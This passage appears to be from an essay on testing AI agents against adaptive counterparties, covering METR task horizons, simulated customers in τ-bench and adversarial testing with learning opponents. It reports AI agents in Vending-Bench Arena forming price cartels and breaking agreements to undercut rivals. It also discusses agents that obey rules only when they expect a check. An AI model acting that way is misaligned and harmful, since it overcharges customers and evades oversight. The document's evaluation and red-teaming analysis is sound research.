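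METR (2026) has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. But METR (2026) notes that none takes over 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer programming tasks would help with that, but they wouldn't add another person or agent for the model to deal with. In an essay on the measure's limits, METR (2026) considers whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone for three years or would need as much feedback from a manager as the person did. The suite can't distinguish these cases, because no task includes a back-and-forth with a human.

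### METR's sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues knew that real work is less tidy than their tasks, so they rated all but the shortest ones on 16 "messiness" factors. Each factor that applies adds a point. Five of them have some bearing on counterparties:

| Factor | What the raters had to decide |
|---|---|
| Dynamic environment | Does the environment change in ways that matter, even if the agent does nothing? |
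| Suboptimal behaviour exploited | Do other agents or programs actively exploit the agent's weaknesses? |
| Real-time coordination | Must the agent coordinate with others, or run several processes at once? |
| Difficult counterfactuals | Is it hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect? |
| Irreversible mistakes | Could a fairly weak worker easily do permanent damage in the first half of the task? |

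The first factor covers drifting counterparties and the second covers some adaptive ones. The fourth covers a shop that can't tell from its records whether customers changed because of its agent.

The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks that take people equally long, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point. If that trend stayed linear, a task scoring 9 would have a success rate 47 percentage points below that of an average task, but no task in the suite is messy enough to check this.

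However, performance did not improve more slowly on messier tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is reasonable evidence that progress isn't confined to the tidiest problems. It is weak evidence about adaptive counterparties, because the tasks were split by total messiness score, and a task can earn three points for a limited resource, an unusual constraint and unclear scoring without involving another agent.

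Developers also can't easily guess which kinds of mess will make an agent perform worse. Kwa and colleagues took a task about finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and removed a hint about where to look. People who completed the changed task took 53 minutes instead of 24. But o1, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 50% of runs instead of 34%, because the hint had led it to search for a slightly wrong name. A developer therefore has to test an agent with reactive counterparties rather than assume that its results will be worse by some fixed amount.

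### Simulated customers

In the τ-bench tests of Yao and colleagues, a language model plays the customer, and the agent passes if it leaves the shop's database in the expected state and its replies contain the required information. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer can also act on their shared environment, as someone might restart a router while a support agent waits.

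The simulated customer can also make mistakes. In one of *UserProxyBench*'s examples, it gave its phone number unprompted, so the agent didn't have to ask for the information it needed. The agent's score hardly reflects the most common fault of this kind. Developers have also begun to train agents against simulated customers, and these agents learn a best response to whatever habits the simulator has.

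Two groups have replaced the simulated customers with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, while most general-purpose models in the customer's role gave it a higher rate, up to 77.8%. GPT-4o shows how the simulated customers differed:

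| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People gave less information at a time and complained more than the simulated customers did. Zhou and colleagues tried to make one simulator more lifelike by rewriting its instructions to reflect these findings. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike as customers.

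Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers can lead to both underestimates and overestimates of an agent's success with people. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so that the simulated average was 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%, close to the simulated average, but the differences were larger at some success rates. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%.

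Chance probably explains part of the first gap. If an agent's real success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so agents failed some of the "impossible" tasks through bad luck. Chance can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent's success rate on these tasks was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A gap of nearly nine points could reverse the ranking of two agents tested with different simulated customers. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) recommends that testers check simulated people against real ones and report how much the results depend on the choice of simulator.

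Neither study measures what happens when customers learn. Zhou and colleagues collected three conversations per task, or 495 in all, so most of their 451 participants talked to the agent only once. Seshadri and colleagues' participants had four conversations each, but on different tasks. In both studies, participants played customers whose wishes the researchers had written down, so they had little reason to look for the agent's weaknesses. Using real people makes the first conversation more realistic, but a shop also needs to know how its agent performs with customers who have talked to it many times.

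Customer ratings don't solve this. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had scored as failures to be successful. Some of these agents may have solved the problem in a way the benchmark didn't allow for. But a customer who talks an agent into an improper refund will also be satisfied, so a shop that rewards its agent for customer satisfaction could be training it to give in to such requests.

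### Simulated markets

Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, lasts much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent running a simulated vending machine business for a year and dealing with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. The agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance, and one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed's summary of another outlet's report. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs, according to Futurism, and the later Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182.

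In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and send money. They know that their rivals are AI agents but not which models they are, because the agents use human pseudonyms. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3 in the round of 24 July 2026. Opus 5 had the best average when it worked alone but came second here, though a gap of $400 in one round doesn't show which model competes better. Press accounts confuse the two versions. For example, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the Arena but quotes the $11,182 that Opus 5 averaged alone.

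The agents' conduct drew more attention than their balances. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle and that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. To see why undercutting is tempting, suppose customers want 300 bottles and always buy the cheapest. At the agreed price, each agent sells 100 bottles and earns $65. An agent that charges a cent less sells all 300 and earns $192. If the others then match its price, each earns $64. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which customers pay higher prices if the agents cooperate. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 also formed a price cartel in an earlier Arena test.

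Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct was more pronounced in the Arena than when agents worked alone. This is expected, since an agent without rivals has nobody to fix prices with. The Arena therefore reveals conduct that a solo test can't. Agents in the Arena adapt to each other, because each can read what the others have done and change its plans. But they adapt only within one simulated year, and each meets only two rivals. A model that deals with thousands of people at once gives them far more chances to find a tactic that works on it.

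### A test with an opponent that learns

Developers could measure this weakness directly by combining methods that researchers have already used on Go programs and language models. For the shop's agent, the test would go like this:

1. Freeze the agent's weights and instructions. If it keeps notes on customers in real use, let it keep them during the test, because an opponent may be able to exploit them.
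2. Choose an opponent that can learn, and state its budget in advance: how many attempts it gets, what it sees after each one, and how much computing power or money it can spend.
3. Let the opponent practise against the agent, and record the agent's loss on every attempt. Repeat this with many separate opponents, and plot the average loss against the number of attempts.
4. Run the same number of attempts with an opponent that forgets everything after each one. If its results stay flat while the learner's improve, the difference comes from learning.
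5. Retrain the agent on the attacks that worked.
6. Start again with a fresh opponent that has the same budget, and compare the new curve with the old one.

The test should also include honest customers throughout. An agent that refuses everybody would have a flat curve, so wrongly refused claims must count as losses.

The table shows invented results for two agents. Each improper refund costs the shop $20, and the figures are average losses per attempt.

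| Attempt | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 10th | $1.20 | $3.00 |
| 25th | $1.40 | $8.00 |
| 50th | $1.60 | $14.00 |
| First, after retraining, with a fresh opponent | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 50th, after retraining, with a fresh opponent | $0.80 | $12.00 |

On first contact, each agent gives in to 5% of improper claims. A benchmark whose simulated customers start afresh every time would rank the two as equals both before and after retraining. By the 50th attempt, however, the opponent gets a refund from Agent A 8% of the time and from Agent B 70% of the time. Retraining teaches Agent B to recognise particular attacks, which cuts its loss on first contact by more than half, but a new opponent still eventually succeeds 60% of the time.

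The loss on each attempt is more informative than whether the opponent ever succeeded. Even if the opponent learned nothing, 50 independent attempts with a 5% chance of success each would produce at least one success 92% of the time, so both agents would look almost equally bad. With 200 opponents, the random error in the 70% figure would be about three percentage points, small enough to tell the agents apart. That takes 10,000 conversations per agent, which is affordable when the opponent is a language model that adapts by reading its own notes. Piche and colleagues spent $300 in fees to train an opponent against GPT-5 nano.

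Developers are most likely to skip step 6, since rerunning the old attacks takes less work. Skipping it is risky because a defence can work against old attacks and fail against new ones, as KataGo's defences did when new adversaries were trained against them. The size of the opponent's budget matters as much. OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, for example, won 99.4% of its games, but mostly against teams that had hardly practised against it. A flat curve shows that one kind of opponent found no weakness within its budget, and a better opponent might still find one.

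### Short tasks as evidence about long dealings

People disagree about how well an agent's good conduct on short tasks predicts its conduct over months. Some think it predicts it well, because the same weights produce the agent's behaviour in both cases and a long relationship consists of many short exchanges. Short tests are also practical to repeat thousands of times, whereas the published solo scores on Vending-Bench 2 come from five runs per model. If an agent did something seriously wrong in one run out of 20, five runs would miss it 77% of the time.

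METR's data offer some support for using results on short tasks to help predict results on longer ones. Averaged across models, success falls quite smoothly as tasks get longer. But the data measure whether agents can finish a task by themselves. An agent might be just as able to run a shop honestly for a year as for a day, and still have more reason to be dishonest over a year.

The opposing view is that some kinds of misconduct emerge only over time and with a counterparty that reacts. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained for the trust game returned a lot of money in the early rounds and nothing in the last. It would have looked generous in a test of only the first three rounds. An agent also has no reason to build trust or change a customer's beliefs if the customer forgets everything before the next trial. Pressure to manipulate can also grow over time, for example when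 a rival starts winning customers with false promises.

A small calculation shows what the two sides actually disagree about. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 60% chance that an agent behaves well in both short tests and long dealings, a 20% chance that it behaves badly in both, and a 20% chance that it behaves well only in short tests. An agent that behaves badly in both passes a short test 10% of the time, and the others always pass. After one pass, the probability that the agent will behave well over the long run is

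0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 73%.

Further passes raise the probability that an agent is good throughout towards 75% but never beyond, because they can't separate these agents from those that are good only at first. If the operator thought that only 2% of agents behaved well just in short tests, and moved the other 18 points to "good in both", the limit would be 97.5%. The limit therefore depends on how many agents behave well only in short tests, which no number of short tests can measure.

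A test's length is also separate from whether the agent's counterparts learn, a distinction that tends to get lost in the argument. An agent can work alone for a simulated year without meeting anyone who learns, and an opponent that has already had 49 attempts may need only a few minutes for the 50th. Developers can therefore save what an opponent has learned and use it in short tests. They can also save the record of a long relationship and start many short tests from its later stages, much as KataGo's developer started some training games from positions with an attack under way. Both methods make late behaviour easier to examine, but they cover only recorded histories, and an agent trained to pass the tests may misbehave elsewhere.

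### Bad goals or poor robustness

An agent may do badly against an adaptive counterparty because it lacks robustness and was misled while trying to do the right thing. It may also have a bad goal and have knowingly pursued something it shouldn't have. Better checks help an agent that was misled, but they could make an agent with a bad goal more effective.

GPT-OSS-120B believed false claims about the rules of a game and lost points, which looks like poor robustness. Claudius, in Project Vend, gave discounts that lost money for its shop. Sol's price cut, by contrast, served Sol's final balance, the only thing the test scored, so it was not a mistake.

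That still doesn't show that Sol has a bad goal of its own, since an agent may be ruthless because its operator told it to maximise profit. Retail Systems also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. A person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest at work, and an agent might likewise treat a simulated market as a game. Andon Labs' co-founder doubts the comparison with human players, because it is less clear for models than for people that they reliably separate simulation from reality in a way that limits what they do.

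Changing one thing at a time would help separate the explanations. If an agent accepts a forged document, the tester can repeat the conversation and tell the agent that the document is forged. An agent that had only been fooled should now refuse. If it gives in anyway, it wasn't relying on the document, and a better forgery detector won't help. Claudius might have failed this test, since it went back to offering discounts within days of announcing that it would stop.

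When misconduct benefits the agent, the tester can remove the benefit and change nothing else. In the Arena, for example, each agent could get a fixed third of the sales whatever it charged, up to a price limit, so that undercutting would gain it nothing. If an agent breaks price agreements only when undercutting is profitable, it probably isn't confused about the agreement. The tester can then add an explicit rule against price fixing and vary whether anyone appears to be checking. An agent that follows the rule in both cases probably fixed prices earlier because its instructions didn't rule it out. An agent that follows the rule only when it expects a check is much more worrying, because it has understood the rule and is evading it.

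Testing the remaining explanation, that the agent is playing a game, requires a comparison with real business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines that language-model agents run in company offices, so the same model could run both a simulated and a real machine under the same instructions. If it fixed prices only in the simulation, that would favour the game explanation, provided it had an equally good opportunity to fix them in the real business. A real machine with no competitor nearby doesn't provide that opportunity, so Andon Labs would need to place rival agents' machines side by side, and to stop any price agreement before customers paid the higher prices.
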